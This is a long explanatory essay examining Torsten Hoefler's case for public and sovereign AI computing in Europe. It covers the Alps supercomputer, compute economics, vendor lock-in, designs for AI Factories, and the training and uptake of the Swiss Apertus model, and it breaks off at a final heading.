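# Torsten Hoefler's case for public and sovereign AI computing in Switzerland and Europe

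## Who Hoefler is and what he has said on the record

Torsten Hoefler, a professor of computer science at ETH Zurich, believes that computing power now decides who can advance artificial intelligence. He does not want the United States and China to be the only countries driving the field, and he thinks Europe can compete if it pools its capacity. No single text contains his whole case, which is spread across interviews, second-hand reports and papers he co-wrote.

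### The basic terms

A supercomputer consists of thousands of processors joined by a fast network so that they can work on one problem. The field is called high-performance computing, or HPC. In Lim's *Defining the Future of AI*, an interview for the magazine Supercomputing Asia, Hoefler explains the principle using the example of sorting a thousand numbers. This is a lot of work for one person, but a hundred people can take ten numbers each. Someone then has to coordinate them. The processors in a supercomputer coordinate over the network, and if it is slow, expensive processors sit idle.

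AI uses computers for training and inference. Training sets a model's parameters, usually in one long run on many processors at once. Inference is each later use of the trained model, and it splits easily into separate small jobs. Hyperscalers are companies that run very large data centres and rent out computing for both; the main ones are Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

Public compute is capacity that the state pays for and allots to researchers or others by public rules, usually in GPU-hours (one hour on one graphics processor, the type of chip that does most AI work). Sovereign compute is capacity that a state, or a group of states, can keep using, direct and replace without a foreign party's consent. The two overlap only in part. A government can own a machine and still rely on a foreign firm for its chips, so sovereignty is a matter of degree. Conciatore, Schuppli and colleagues (2026),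 in *Beyond Pre-Training*, write that effective autonomy requires control over the whole chain from preparing the data to deploying the model. On their account, a country that trains its own model but has to adapt it on a commercial cloud is only partly autonomous.

### CSCS and Alps

Conciatore and his co-authors work at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which belongs to ETH Zurich and is based in Lugano. *Using Acceleration as a Service (XaaS)*, a September 2025 slide deck by Bianco, Hoefler and colleagues, gives the centre's mission since 2015 as running a computing and data infrastructure that "supports world-class science in Switzerland". This description of the mission does not mention industry or national independence. Scientists from anywhere in the world may apply to use the infrastructure.

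The centre's main machine is Alps. According to ETH Zurich's *'Alps' supercomputer inaugurated* (2024), the university opened it on 14 September 2024 with Federal Councillor Guy Parmelin present, who credited the joint efforts of the Confederation, cantons and communes. CSCS's *A Research Infrastructure for science with extreme-scale data and computing needs* lists 10,752 NVIDIA Grace Hopper processors, four in each of 2,688 nodes. Each Grace Hopper combines a conventional 72-core processor with an H100 graphics processor. CSCS installed these processors between January and June 2024, but the first Alps cabinets date from October 2020. Alps also has 1,024 nodes with ordinary AMD processors and about 300 with other NVIDIA and AMD accelerators. Hewlett Packard Enterprise supplied the system and its network and, like NVIDIA and AMD, is an American company.

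According to CSCS, Alps has a sustained performance of 434.9 petaflops, or 434.9 million billion calculations per second. For BF16, a coarse 16-bit number format that suits AI, the figure is 10 exaflops, or 10,000 petaflops. Alps is used for other work as well as AI, and software divides it into virtual clusters, including one for MeteoSwiss's weather forecasts, one for the general user programme and one for machine learning. Most of the hardware is in Lugano, with further parts in Lausanne, at the Paul Scherrer Institute and in Bologna. Alps is also the central element of the Swiss AI Initiative. ETH Zurich and its sister university EPFL in Lausanne founded the initiative, which used Alps to train the language model Apertus.

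### His work, his post and his outside ties

Hoefler earned his doctorate at Indiana University and taught at the University of Illinois before he joined ETH Zurich, where he received tenure in 2017 and a full professorship in 2020. He directs the university's Scalable Parallel Computing Laboratory. Around the start of 2024 he became CSCS's chief architect for machine learning. He told Lim that the job involved helping Schuppli, the centre's senior architect, design Alps to train large language models as well as models for weather, climate and health.

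His research bears on the case because it makes AI training cheaper. The Association for Computing Machinery gave him its 2024 Prize in Computing, worth $250,000, for contributions to high-performance computing and "the ongoing AI revolution" (ACM, 2025). When Russo (2025) asked him in an interview for CSCS what had earned the prize, he named many pieces of work, mostly joint, which together sped up the training of AI models on supercomputers by a factor of 10 to 1000. Some concern the network and the software that lets thousands of processors exchange results. Others reduce the arithmetic. A model consists of many numbers, stored by default with 32 or even 64 bits each, and most do not need that precision. In 2017 Hoefler and his collaborators stored some with 4 or 8 bits and trained about ten times faster. A related method, sparsification, leaves out the connections in a neural network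 that a given problem does not need.

Savings of this size lower the price of entry for public centres and everyone else. Hoefler told ACM (2024) that his laboratory concentrates on the kind of workloads and systems that trained GPT-3 and GPT-4. He added that, within Microsoft, he and his colleagues coined the term "3D parallelism" for splitting a training job along three axes at once. Better methods let a small machine do more, but they do not change its size relative to a large one, which is mostly what the case for public compute is about.

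Hoefler describes himself on *Torsten Hoefler's Home Page* as a long-term consultant to Microsoft on large-scale AI and networking. In June 2024 he was also co-chair of the transport working group of the Ultra Ethernet Consortium, an industry body that designs network protocols for very large AI machines and that he says he helped to start. The consortium's *UEC Celebrates Torsten Hoefler on Receiving the 2024 ACM Prize in Computing* (2025) quotes him as looking forward to "continuing my active participation". He is also a senior fellow of ADIA Lab, a research institution in Abu Dhabi backed by the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, which invests on behalf of the emirate's government. His project there dealt with computing for climate simulation.

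Hoefler's consultancy for Microsoft is no reason to call his case insincere. He discloses it, and by urging Europe to build up its own capacity he is, if anything, arguing against his client's interest. The consultancy is a reason not to read hostility towards hyperscalers into remarks that contain none. It might also explain some of what he leaves unsaid, though outsiders cannot establish that. The other two ties matter less. Better network protocols serve any buyer of large machines, public or private, and the fellowship mainly shows that he also cooperates outside Europe. Lim lists Tsinghua University in Beijing among his partners, along with institutes in Singapore, Japan and Australia.

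His post at CSCS is at least as much a reason for caution. Public funding for supercomputing goes to centres like CSCS, and as an architect of Alps he is likely to think well of what such machines can do.

### What he said, and what others said for him

Lim's interview is the oldest of the relevant ones. It is undated, but Hoefler says in it that Alps will arrive "early this year", which places it at the start of 2024. He calls AI "nearly synonymous with HPC" and names algorithms, data and computing as its three drivers. He says that CSCS is turning into a more AI-focused centre "inspired by leading data center providers", so at that point he saw the big commercial operators as a model to learn from. He also says that rules for AI will fail if only one country or a few adopt them. He does not mention Europe's dependence on others.

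The political half of Hoefler's case rests on one sentence from the CSCS interview of 26 March 2025. Russo asked what the prize meant for AI in Switzerland and Europe, and Hoefler answered that it confirmed a shared ambition of "not letting the United States and China be the only ones" to drive AI forward. This is the firmest evidence there is, because it is his own words in print, but it is very short. He does not say what harm would follow if the two countries were the only ones, names no company, and moves straight on to the quality of Swiss research and the strengths of Alps. In the same interview he called Alps the biggest AI-capable supercomputer in Europe. That description was out of date by September, when DW's *Europe's Fastest Supercomputer* (2025) reported that a machine in western Germany had begun work as the fastest on the continent.

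That month Hoefler spoke to reporters at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, where prize-winning mathematicians and computer scientists meet younger colleagues. In *Computer Scientist Torsten Hoefler Calls for Rethinking Education*, the Bulgarian news agency BTA reports his view that Europe can compete if it acts as one. The article paraphrases him on this point but quotes him directly on others, so the wording may well be the reporter's.

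*AI Factories* (Garcia Lopez, Barcelona Pons and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper from September 2025, comes closer to the subject of dependence. It discusses the EU-backed centres of that name, which offer AI computing and support and mostly build on existing public supercomputers. Hoefler is one of ten authors, another of whom works at IBM Research in New York. They describe sovereign AI as local control over data, computing and models, and they see the EU's investment as a way to "counter the lack of large European cloud platforms and AI services". They add that the investment could prove a risky bet if it fails to create the right environment for start-ups. Most of this reports what governments want. Their own argument is about engineering. They say that supercomputers are hard for non-experts to use, and that they should run cloud software alongside their traditional software and share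 processors between the two. They also want AI Factories to connect to outside clouds, with public cloud services as the main front end for inference. Hoefler shares this position as a co-author, but the paper does not show which parts he would have written alone, and it is hardly a call to break with the hyperscalers.

Swissnex, Switzerland's network for promoting its science abroad, wrote the boldest phrases attached to Hoefler's name. It invited him to a public dialogue in Osaka in January 2026, and its promotional announcement promised a "strategic roadmap for the post-hyperscaler era" and called him a central figure in "Europe's push for sovereign compute capabilities". According to *AI at Scale*, Swissnex's summary of what he said there, he argued that computation has replaced data as the defining resource. The summary mentions neither hyperscalers nor sovereignty.

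Hoefler's other appearances add little to his case for public and sovereign computing. He was programme chair of ISC 2025, a leading supercomputing conference, and recorded a podcast there, which Scaling Intelligence announced as covering his views on why AI is HPC and on low-precision arithmetic. The episode summary of ACM ByteCast's *Torsten Hoefler* (2025) mentions his career, parallel training and the use of reasoning models as scientific collaborators, but not who owns the machines. A technical paper of November 2026, the first on Hoefler's publication list, examines how sensitive AI workloads on up to 4,096 graphics processors are to network speed. The results help a centre decide when a faster network is worth its price, but they are not about policy.

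Hoefler's colleagues and employers have been more outspoken about digital sovereignty, and their views are easily mistaken for his. EPFL's *Joint initiative for trustworthy AI*, a launch text for the Swiss AI Initiative, presents Alps as protection for Switzerland's digital sovereignty and notes that a handful of multinationals own most infrastructure of this kind. CSCS director Thomas Schulthess explains why a country can be digitally sovereign but not autonomous in *Wie das CSCS und Apertus die KI-Zukunft der Schweiz sichern* (2026), published in the Swiss trade outlet Netzwoche. Hoefler may agree with both, but he has not said so in any of these interviews.

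Hoefler also does not argue in full against dependence on American hyperscalers in any of these sources. His one direct remark is about countries, and the steps from that remark to a case about companies, public machines and European budgets are a reconstruction.

### The case in four premises

Put in order, the argument runs as follows. The evidence that Hoefler himself holds each premise varies a good deal.

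1. **Computing power is the deciding resource in AI.** The host's summary from Osaka attributes this to him. His own words from 2024 support something weaker, that computing is one of three drivers.
2. **Whoever lacks computing power depends on those who have it.** He has not said this outright. It is the most natural reason for his remark about the United States and China, and the joint paper on AI Factories reports it as a worry of governments.
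3. **Public machines with open results can reduce that dependence.** His work on Alps fits this premise, and he has praised the machine as a tool for open science. The explicit link to sovereignty comes from the institutions around him.
4. **Europe can reach the necessary scale by pooling its capacity.** This rests on BTA's paraphrase.

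## Why computing power creates dependence

The first premise, that computing power is the deciding resource in AI, comes from the Osaka dialogue of January 2026. According to Swissnex, Hoefler disputed that "data is the new oil", although he accepted that large datasets mattered a great deal in AI's early development. Swissnex adds that the ability to design, operate and sustain large computing infrastructure increasingly shapes who can advance AI research. Its summary combines a broad claim about AI with a narrower one about research. The narrower claim is easier to defend, and it covers the skill of running large machines as well as the machines themselves.

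### Three eras

Hoefler gave his reasons more fully in a talk in Providence, Rhode Island, in September 2025. His slides, *From Large Language Models to Reasoning Language Models* (2025), divide the recent history of the field into three eras, each needing more computing than the last.

In the era of model size, from the transformer design of 2017 to GPT-3 and its successors, developers improved models mainly by adding parameters. A model uses every parameter to process each token (a word or part of a word) it reads, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about ten times the computing for the same text. Hoefler's example is Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters and took weeks to train.

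The era of data began when ChatGPT raised the question of how to serve millions of customers at a profit. A small model costs less to run than a large one, and it can be just as good if it is trained on more and better text. Hoefler's example is Meta's Llama (2023). The developer saves money each time the model is used but spends more on training it. Hoefler writes on his slide, "Needs even more (pre)training compute!"

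Text is finite, however. Hoefler quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who expects this kind of training to end because "we have but one internet". In the era of reasoning, which began with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, the growth in computing shifts from training to inference. A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it answers. In the design that Hoefler sketches, one language model proposes possible next steps, another estimates how promising each one is, and a search procedure also used in the Go program AlphaGo explores the branches. He estimates that each step can take up to thousands of inferences. Many reasoning models use less computation because they write out one long chain of thought instead.

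Developers had good reason to pay for this. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before. The acceleration began in April 2024 and roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, though the timing alone does not prove that they caused it.

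### A thousandfold saving

Hoefler's own research seems to undercut the premise. If he can make AI a thousand times cheaper, computing power should matter less.

Part of the saving comes from quantization, which means storing numbers in fewer bits. Hoefler cites a finding that neurons in the hippocampus reliably distinguish 24 strengths of connection, which is only 4.6 bits of information. He credits quantization with a tenfold reduction in data. With sparsification, he has obtained models that lack 95% of their connections but have essentially the same quality and cost up to 20 times less. He puts the combined gain from compression at a factor of 100.

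The rest comes from cheaper networks. In an earlier version of the talk, *From Big Large Language Models to Fast Reasoning Language Models* (Paris, June 2025), he put the price of a conventional high-speed network for about 16,000 processors at $680 million. Such a network lets any processor reach any other at full speed, but AI training rarely needs that, because each processor mostly exchanges data with a few fixed neighbours. Hoefler's alternative, HammingMesh, joins small groups of processors by short, cheap connections on a circuit board and uses switches only to link the boards in rows and columns. He says this makes bandwidth 10 to 15 times cheaper.

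Hoefler puts the total at "more than 1,000 times", apparently by multiplying 100 by 10 to 15. This is generous, because a cheaper network does not make the processors cheaper, so the cost of a whole system would fall by less. He presents the figure as the combined effect of the methods he discussed, not as a measurement on one machine.

Quantization is the easiest of these methods to check. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, a paper that Hoefler co-wrote, compressed models of about the size of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. There are eight bits in a byte, so the parameters need:

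- at 16 bits: 175 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 350 GB
- at 4 bits: 175 billion × 4 ÷ 8 ≈ 88 GB
- at 3 bits: 175 billion × 3 ÷ 8 ≈ 66 GB

NVIDIA's A100 processor has up to 80 GB of memory, so only the 3-bit version fits. In practice the model took about 63 GB, probably because the team counts a gigabyte slightly differently. The intermediate results it keeps while handling a text of 2,048 tokens took about another 9 GB, so the model could run on one processor instead of five.

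Plain rounding to 3 bits ruins a model. GPTQ rounds the parameters column by column, and after each column it adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the error. On a standard test, perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text, rose from 8.34 to 8.68 with GPTQ and to about 7,300 with plain rounding. The compression took about four hours on one processor, and the compressed model wrote text about three times as fast as the original.

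Those four hours are for compressing a model that has already been trained. Frantar and his co-authors estimate that training a model this size takes tens to hundreds of GPU-years. Even ten GPU-years is roughly 88,000 GPU-hours, more than 20,000 times what the compression takes. The compressed model runs faster because it moves less data, but it does the same amount of arithmetic. The method therefore helps a university that wants to run a published model, but not one that wants to train its own.

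Hoefler has also made training cheaper. In Paris he estimated that one set of software improvements would save $3.6 million on training GPT-3 at Amazon's cloud prices. Such a large saving is possible only because training is so expensive.

### Where the savings go

The order of Hoefler's slides implies that new demand absorbs the savings, which would resolve the apparent contradiction, though he does not put it in those words. After the thousandfold total he asks "What now?", turns to reasoning models and concludes "We need cheaper compute". In Paris he also wrote that reducing cost "remains imperative to continue scaling", suggesting that savings make the next increase affordable.

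Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that better software lets a developer reach the same capability with less computing, or greater capability with the same amount. A company racing its rivals will usually choose greater capability. Hoefler's price chart shows this pattern. The price of GPT-3.5 fell from $60 per million tokens in late 2021 to $2 in March 2023, but by then GPT-4 had arrived at $120. At the end of 2024, GPT-4o cost $10 and the reasoning model o1 cost $60.

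In the GPTQ example, 2,048 tokens of text take up 9 GB, so a chain of reasoning ten times as long would take up about 90 GB in a model of the same design, more than the whole processor holds. Newer designs store less per token, but they also handle much longer texts.

Spending is a rough test of whether more efficient methods reduce the need for computing. If they did, the leading companies' computing bills should level off as methods improve, but the bills have kept rising. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. This fits Hoefler's view, but it also reflects a growing number of customers, and it does not show that a smaller developer needs more computing than before. A better test would measure each year how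 far the best model that anyone can train with a fixed amount of computing trails the frontier. If the gap widens, computing power decides who can compete, but if it narrows, everyone is benefiting from more efficient methods.

### Anthropic's figures on training

Anthropic published new evidence on this point on 4 December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years (Kaplan, 2026). He was writing about how laboratories might pace AI development, not who can compete. He disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 arithmetic operations. He added that public estimates have typically been too high.

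A large public machine could perform that many operations. At its rated 10 exaflops, or 10^19 operations per second, Alps would need 10^7 seconds, which is just under four months. Real training runs reach perhaps a third to a half of the rated speed, so eight months to a year is more realistic, and no other user could run anything during that time.

The word "most" needs a caveat. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes that the count includes the reinforcement learning that follows the initial training. But Vladimir Nesov replies that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more.

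Kaplan's statement weakens the strong form of the first premise. If better algorithms explain most of the recent progress, computing power alone does not decide who advances. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also estimates that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 operations today would take less than 3 × 10^24 in two years, if the latecomer knows the methods. Hoefler's 2024 statement to Lim that algorithms, data and computing all drive AI fits this evidence better than the Osaka summary does.

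The narrower claim about research survives, because Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, explains why. Researchers think of improvements and write the code, but they need computing to find out which ideas work. He uses a simple model in which

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

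With the same staff, ten times the computing would then make progress almost three times as fast. The exponents are assumptions, but even with different ones, neither staff nor computing is worth much without the other.

Some improvements are also hard to spot on a small machine. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* compares the transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. In experiments with about 10^15 operations, the transformer's advantage was equivalent to a sixfold increase in computing. At 10^17 operations the figure was 28-fold, and an extrapolation to the scale at which Google introduced the transformer gives about 91-fold. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that some innovations even do harm at small scale. A laboratory with little computing might therefore reject them.

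The cost of training a finished model is therefore a poor guide to the cost of being able to make one. Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to the software blogger Willison (2025). The company spends far more on computing as a whole, which includes running experiments and serving customers. A public centre could probably afford the final training run, but it would find it harder to pay for the experiments that come before, and it cannot copy algorithms that the leading companies keep secret.

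### Why renting does not end dependence

Kaplan's figures concern how much computing a developer needs, and they do not refute the second premise. A developer who does not own that much has to get it from someone else, most obviously by renting it. This dependence is a serious concern only if the developer cannot easily switch suppliers.

Hoefler has addressed this in print. Hoefler, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *XaaS*, propose a common way of running demanding software on both commercial clouds and public supercomputers. They say that the interface between a cloud provider and its user should ideally be as simple as a power socket, and they explain why it is not. Take a start-up that trains a model on a rented machine:

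1. **Joining is cheap.** The provider may offer free starting credits and charges nothing for bringing data in.
2. **The software becomes specific to the provider.** The start-up can pack its own program into a container, a standard bundle that runs on many systems. But the services around it, such as storage and inference, usually have interfaces that work only with that provider. The more of them the start-up uses, the more code it would have to rewrite elsewhere.
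3. **The data piles up.** Training data, saved versions of the model and customer records all sit with the provider, which charges for moving them out.
4. **A better offer is no longer enough.** A rival has to be cheaper by more than the cost of rewriting the software and moving the data. The provider could lower that cost by adopting common interfaces but has little incentive to do so.

The paper calls the result "involuntary gravity towards a specific vendor". The usual term is vendor lock-in, in which the cost of leaving keeps a customer with a supplier even when a better offer exists. Two of the eleven authors work at Microsoft and one at NVIDIA, so the criticism comes partly from within the industry. The paper describes the mechanism but does not measure it, and gives no figures for what it costs a typical customer to switch.

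They also find similar lock-in at public centres, where users often stay for years or even decades. Moving huge amounts of data and setting up a new environment are hard there too, and people get used to their colleagues and routines. Lock-in would therefore remain if a public machine replaced a commercial cloud, but the commercial motive for it would be gone and a domestic institution would control access.

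A start-up in Ohio faces the same exit costs as one in Zurich. Lock-in becomes a question of sovereignty for Switzerland or the EU because the main providers are American and answer to another government. Hoefler and his co-authors do not make that argument. They propose software that users can move between providers, and regulators could pursue the same goal by requiring common interfaces. Lock-in alone is therefore at least as strong an argument for portability as for public machines.

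Portability helps only if another supplier has spare computing capacity. In *Dylan Patel* (2026), an August episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, the industry analyst Dylan Patel argues that Anthropic and OpenAI are on course to control most of the world's usable computing power by 2028. They earn more from each processor than other customers do, so they can outbid those customers. This is one analyst's forecast, but if it proves right, a European laboratory with portable software might still be unable to rent capacity it can afford.

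## What public computing should offer researchers and the public

If European laboratories cannot count on renting capacity, public machines are the obvious alternative. The third premise is that such machines reduce dependence when their results are open. This premise combines owning a machine, giving people usable access to it and publishing what it produces, which often don't occur together. A state can own a supercomputer that only specialists know how to use, while a commercial cloud gives almost anyone easy access to machines that the public does not own. The Allen Institute for AI, a private American non-profit, publishes its OLMo language models with their training data and code. Hoefler has worked mostly on ownership and access, as an architect of Alps and as a co-author of proposals to make supercomputers easier to use.

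### Why supercomputers serve newcomers badly

Users of a supercomputer submit jobs to a queue, and a scheduler assigns each job a fixed set of processors for hours or days. This suits training a large model, which needs thousands of processors for a long and predictable stretch, but not inference, because people send questions to a chatbot at irregular times and expect an answer within seconds. The AI Factories paper by Garcia Lopez and colleagues, which Hoefler co-signed, points out that the queue can take minutes or days. A commercial cloud can handle irregular demand because it runs many customers' programs on the same machines and adds capacity when demand rises. It is also more reliable. The XaaS paper by Hoefler and colleagues reports that supercomputers are often down for days at a time during working hours. A simulation can resume from its last saved state after such an outage, but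 a public service cannot be offline that long.

Newcomers also have to decide how many processors to reserve, install their software and divide the work. Most AI developers learned to work on clouds, with tools such as Kubernetes, which starts programs on a cluster and moves or restarts them when necessary. Garcia Lopez and his co-authors worry that inexperienced users will reserve too many processors or run programs that use only a few of them. They also cite research at Google in which analysing and validating data and models took more computing than training did. That finding applies to companies building smaller models for their own use. For large language models, training takes more computing than the other work, and Bianco and colleagues put the initial training at 99% of the resources in a slide.

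### Three designs for an AI Factory

Garcia Lopez and his co-authors compare three ways of adding AI services to an existing supercomputer. The most conservative leaves the machine as it is and puts a simple website in front of the job queue. AI developers would still face a steep learning curve, and the queue would still rule out services that have to grow and shrink with demand.

A centre can instead buy a separate cloud system, such as a ready-made one from NVIDIA, and run it beside the supercomputer. AI users then get the tools they know, but neither system can use the other's idle processors. For example, a centre might have 1,000 processors in each system. If chatbot traffic needs 1,200 one evening while researchers need only 600, the chatbot's users have to wait although 400 processors are idle.

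The authors prefer to link the two systems. Experts would keep their queue and everyone else would move to the cloud side, but the two sides would share idle processors and work on the same data. In the example, the centre would need 1,800 of its 2,000 processors and nobody would wait. Outside clouds would handle most contact with the public, because few European supercomputing centres have the staff or money to become cloud providers. The authors hope that European clouds will take on this role and point to the EU's 8ra initiative, which has more than 120 partners in 12 member states.

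The argument for linking is that it would reduce waste, which is convincing when processors are this expensive, but it leaves open what the extra software and security work would cost. CSCS already does part of this. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026), which Hoefler also co-wrote, explains that the centre can move processors from one user community to another by relabelling them in software. Staff still do this by hand, which is fine for monthly changes in priorities but far too slow to follow chatbot traffic during an evening. CSCS is also moving a smaller, older part of Alps to Kubernetes for long-running inference.

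Garcia Lopez and his co-authors consider NVIDIA's platform the most advanced on the market, but they warn that relying on it could lead to vendor lock-in. They recommend open-source software instead, including OpenNebula and IBM's Vela. One author works at OpenNebula and another at IBM, so their choice of examples is not neutral.

### Moving between public and commercial machines

XaaS, or Acceleration as a Service, is meant to let a user take the same program to a public centre or a commercial cloud. The generic libraries inside an ordinary container cannot make full use of a supercomputer's network and processors. Hoefler and his co-authors propose to solve this in three steps:

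1. The user builds a container with standard versions of the libraries that matter most for speed.
2. When the container starts, the host machine replaces them with versions tuned to its own hardware.
3. On another provider's machine, the same container receives that provider's versions.

The replacement works only if the libraries are compatible. Two common versions of the library that processors use to exchange messages have incompatible interfaces, so a provider has to support both. Programs that do most of their computation outside such libraries need recompiling for each type of processor, which undermines the idea of building a program once and running it anywhere.

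The authors call the location of data a "somewhat fundamental issue", but how serious it is depends on the field. The prepared training data for Apertus took up 63 terabytes, which would take about 20 minutes to transfer over CSCS's external connection at its full speed of 400 gigabits per second. Hoefler told Lim that a detailed set of climate simulations can produce over an exabyte, and one exabyte would take more than seven months to transfer over the same connection. For language models, the fees for taking data out of a cloud are probably a bigger obstacle than the transfer time.

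The Apertus team trained its model in containers of this kind, so the method works on at least one large machine. But with some container versions, a custom part of the model failed to compile, and CSCS engineers had to write a replacement. A small research group running an ordinary program could probably move to a new machine with little effort, but a team using thousands of processors would need engineers who know that machine.

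### Who gets time on Alps

The Swiss AI Initiative has its own share of the Alps supercomputer. At its launch, it planned to use ten million GPU-hours over 12 months, and more than 75 professors from across Switzerland had signed up, according to Cyber Valley's *ETH Zurich launches joint initiative for trustworthy AI*. By mid-2025, it had over 800 researchers from more than ten Swiss institutions and over 20 million GPU-hours a year, according to EPFL's *A language model built for the public good*. The ETH Board, which oversees the two federal universities and their sister institutes, is supporting it financially from 2025 to 2028.

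The 10,752 Grace Hopper processors in Alps can supply about 94 million GPU-hours a year, so the initiative has a little over a fifth of them. Spread evenly, 20 million hours would give each researcher the use of about three processors all year round. The actual distribution is far from even, because the largest Apertus run alone took over six million. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, acknowledges that there is debate about the allocation, according to Ibrahim (2026), in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*

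Researchers normally apply to public centres with a project proposal and, if they succeed, receive a fixed number of computing hours for a fixed period. Hoefler and his co-authors argue that this gives research groups little reason to spend staff time making their programs efficient, because they cannot turn unused hours into salaries. Cloud customers, by contrast, pay for the computing they waste.

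The initiative is mainly for researchers, including some from abroad whom it has invited to work on multilingual models. Small companies and public services are supposed to benefit from the models, software and expertise it produces, and it also planned a programme for start-ups. So Alps reduces dependence for most people outside the universities only if its published results are good enough to use.

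### Apertus, the test case

Apertus, the initiative's best-known result, is a fully open model. An open-weight model comes with its parameters, which anyone can download and run. A fully open model also comes with its training code and either the data or the means to rebuild it. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Both were trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, and about 40% of the text was not in English.

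The team honored the robots.txt files in which website owners tell AI companies not to use their text. It applied the January 2025 versions of these files to web pages collected since 2013. The conference version of *Apertus* (2026) estimates that this removed about 8% of the English data and 4% of the rest. To keep the model from memorizing passages, the team also left out a random 2% of the tokens when scoring the model's predictions.

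Hoefler's part in this was fairly small, and he contributed more to the machine than to the model. He is one of twelve advisors on the first version. Antoine Bosselut and Martin Jaggi of EPFL and Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich led the project.

#### The cost of training

During training, every parameter takes part in about six arithmetic operations per token, two when the model makes its prediction and four when the software works out how to correct it. For the larger model this gives:

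6 × 70 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 operations

This is roughly a sixteenth of 10^26, the level that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under.

Coles and his co-authors measured the training software's speed on 4,096 processors at about 723 tokens per second per processor. At that rate, training on 15 trillion tokens takes about 5.8 million GPU-hours, close to the reported total of over six million. Each processor performed about 300 trillion operations per second, a third of its rated speed. At that efficiency, a run of 10^26 operations would occupy the whole of Alps for about a year, which supports the prediction by Bianco and his co-authors that "Soon Alps will be too small for pre-training LLMs".

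#### What went wrong

The main run took about three months, and the whole campaign about eight. Much of the engineers' time went on faults that appear only when thousands of processors work together for weeks:

- **Storage.** The training data was on disks that other Alps users shared, so unrelated jobs slowed the training. The team moved it to faster flash storage.
- **Network.** Short control messages got stuck in congestion. CSCS and its suppliers traced the delay to a network library that put them in the wrong class of traffic, and corrected it.
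- **Driver and operating system.** A bug in Linux kept crashing processors. A fix had existed since 2022, but the newest version validated for Alps did not include it, so the engineers built a workaround into NVIDIA's driver.
- **Memory.** The system filled the graphics processors' memory with copies of files and failed to clear them. CSCS emptied the memory before each job until a new driver solved the problem.

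A later fault shows why small tests miss such problems. Programs on the same node sometimes chose the same network port and failed. The risk was about 0.6% at small scale, but the chance of at least one failure on 256 nodes is 1 − 0.994^256, or roughly 78%.

Switzerland needed expertise as well as the Alps supercomputer to train a large model. CSCS had to build up a staff who could find such faults, and it still needed help from its suppliers. Four of the paper's authors work at NVIDIA or Hewlett Packard Enterprise.

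### How good Apertus is, and who uses it

The first version of Apertus disappointed many people, and some users called it unusable. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, an AI company in Ticino that works extensively with the model, told Ibrahim that it was around two years behind the best American models when it came out in September 2025.

The initiative released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026, and Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) announced that anyone could use it through Public AI's online service. The team continued training the existing models, the larger on another 2 trillion tokens and the smaller on another 4 trillion, adding images and audio. By the same formula, the larger model's extra training took about 8.4 × 10^23 operations, an eighth as many as the original run.

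*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) compares the new version with its predecessor and with other models. The table gives the results for calling software tools correctly and for finding and combining information in long texts. All scores are percentages, and a dash means no result.

| Model | Openness | Tool use | Text of 64,000 tokens | Text of 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0, 70B | Fully open | 58.0 | 69.4 | – |
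| Apertus 1.5, 70B | Fully open | 70.1 | 77.0 | 65.9 |
| OLMo 3.1, 32B | Fully open | 73.8 | 61.4 | – |
| Llama 3.3, 70B (Meta) | Open-weight | 71.6 | 84.7 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3.5, 9B (Alibaba) | Open-weight | 69.1 | 95.8 | 94.1 |

Apertus has almost caught up with Llama 3.3 in tool use, but Llama 3.3 dates from December 2024. The comparison with Qwen3.5 is more worrying, because Qwen3.5 has about an eighth of the parameters yet nearly matches Apertus in tool use and is far better at long texts. Apertus does better in some less common languages. The smaller version of Apertus 1.5 gets 44% of words wrong when transcribing spoken Polish, against 65% for the best of three rival audio models.

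Schlag says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that the project "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies", so uptake is a fairer test, and it has been mixed. Ibrahim reports over four million downloads, but Lavrovsky knows of only about 70 outside deployments and a little more than a hundred adapted versions. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive documents, and the Basel news outlet Bajour uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, tested it for answering citizens' questions but has not yet used it for clients, mainly because too much of its output is unsupported by the sources it is given. The Apertus team has had little feedback from ordinary users. It hopes to get more from volunteers who use the Swiss company Proton's assistant, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo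 spannen zusammen* (2026). Apertus 2.0 is due in 2027.

### Are open weights enough?

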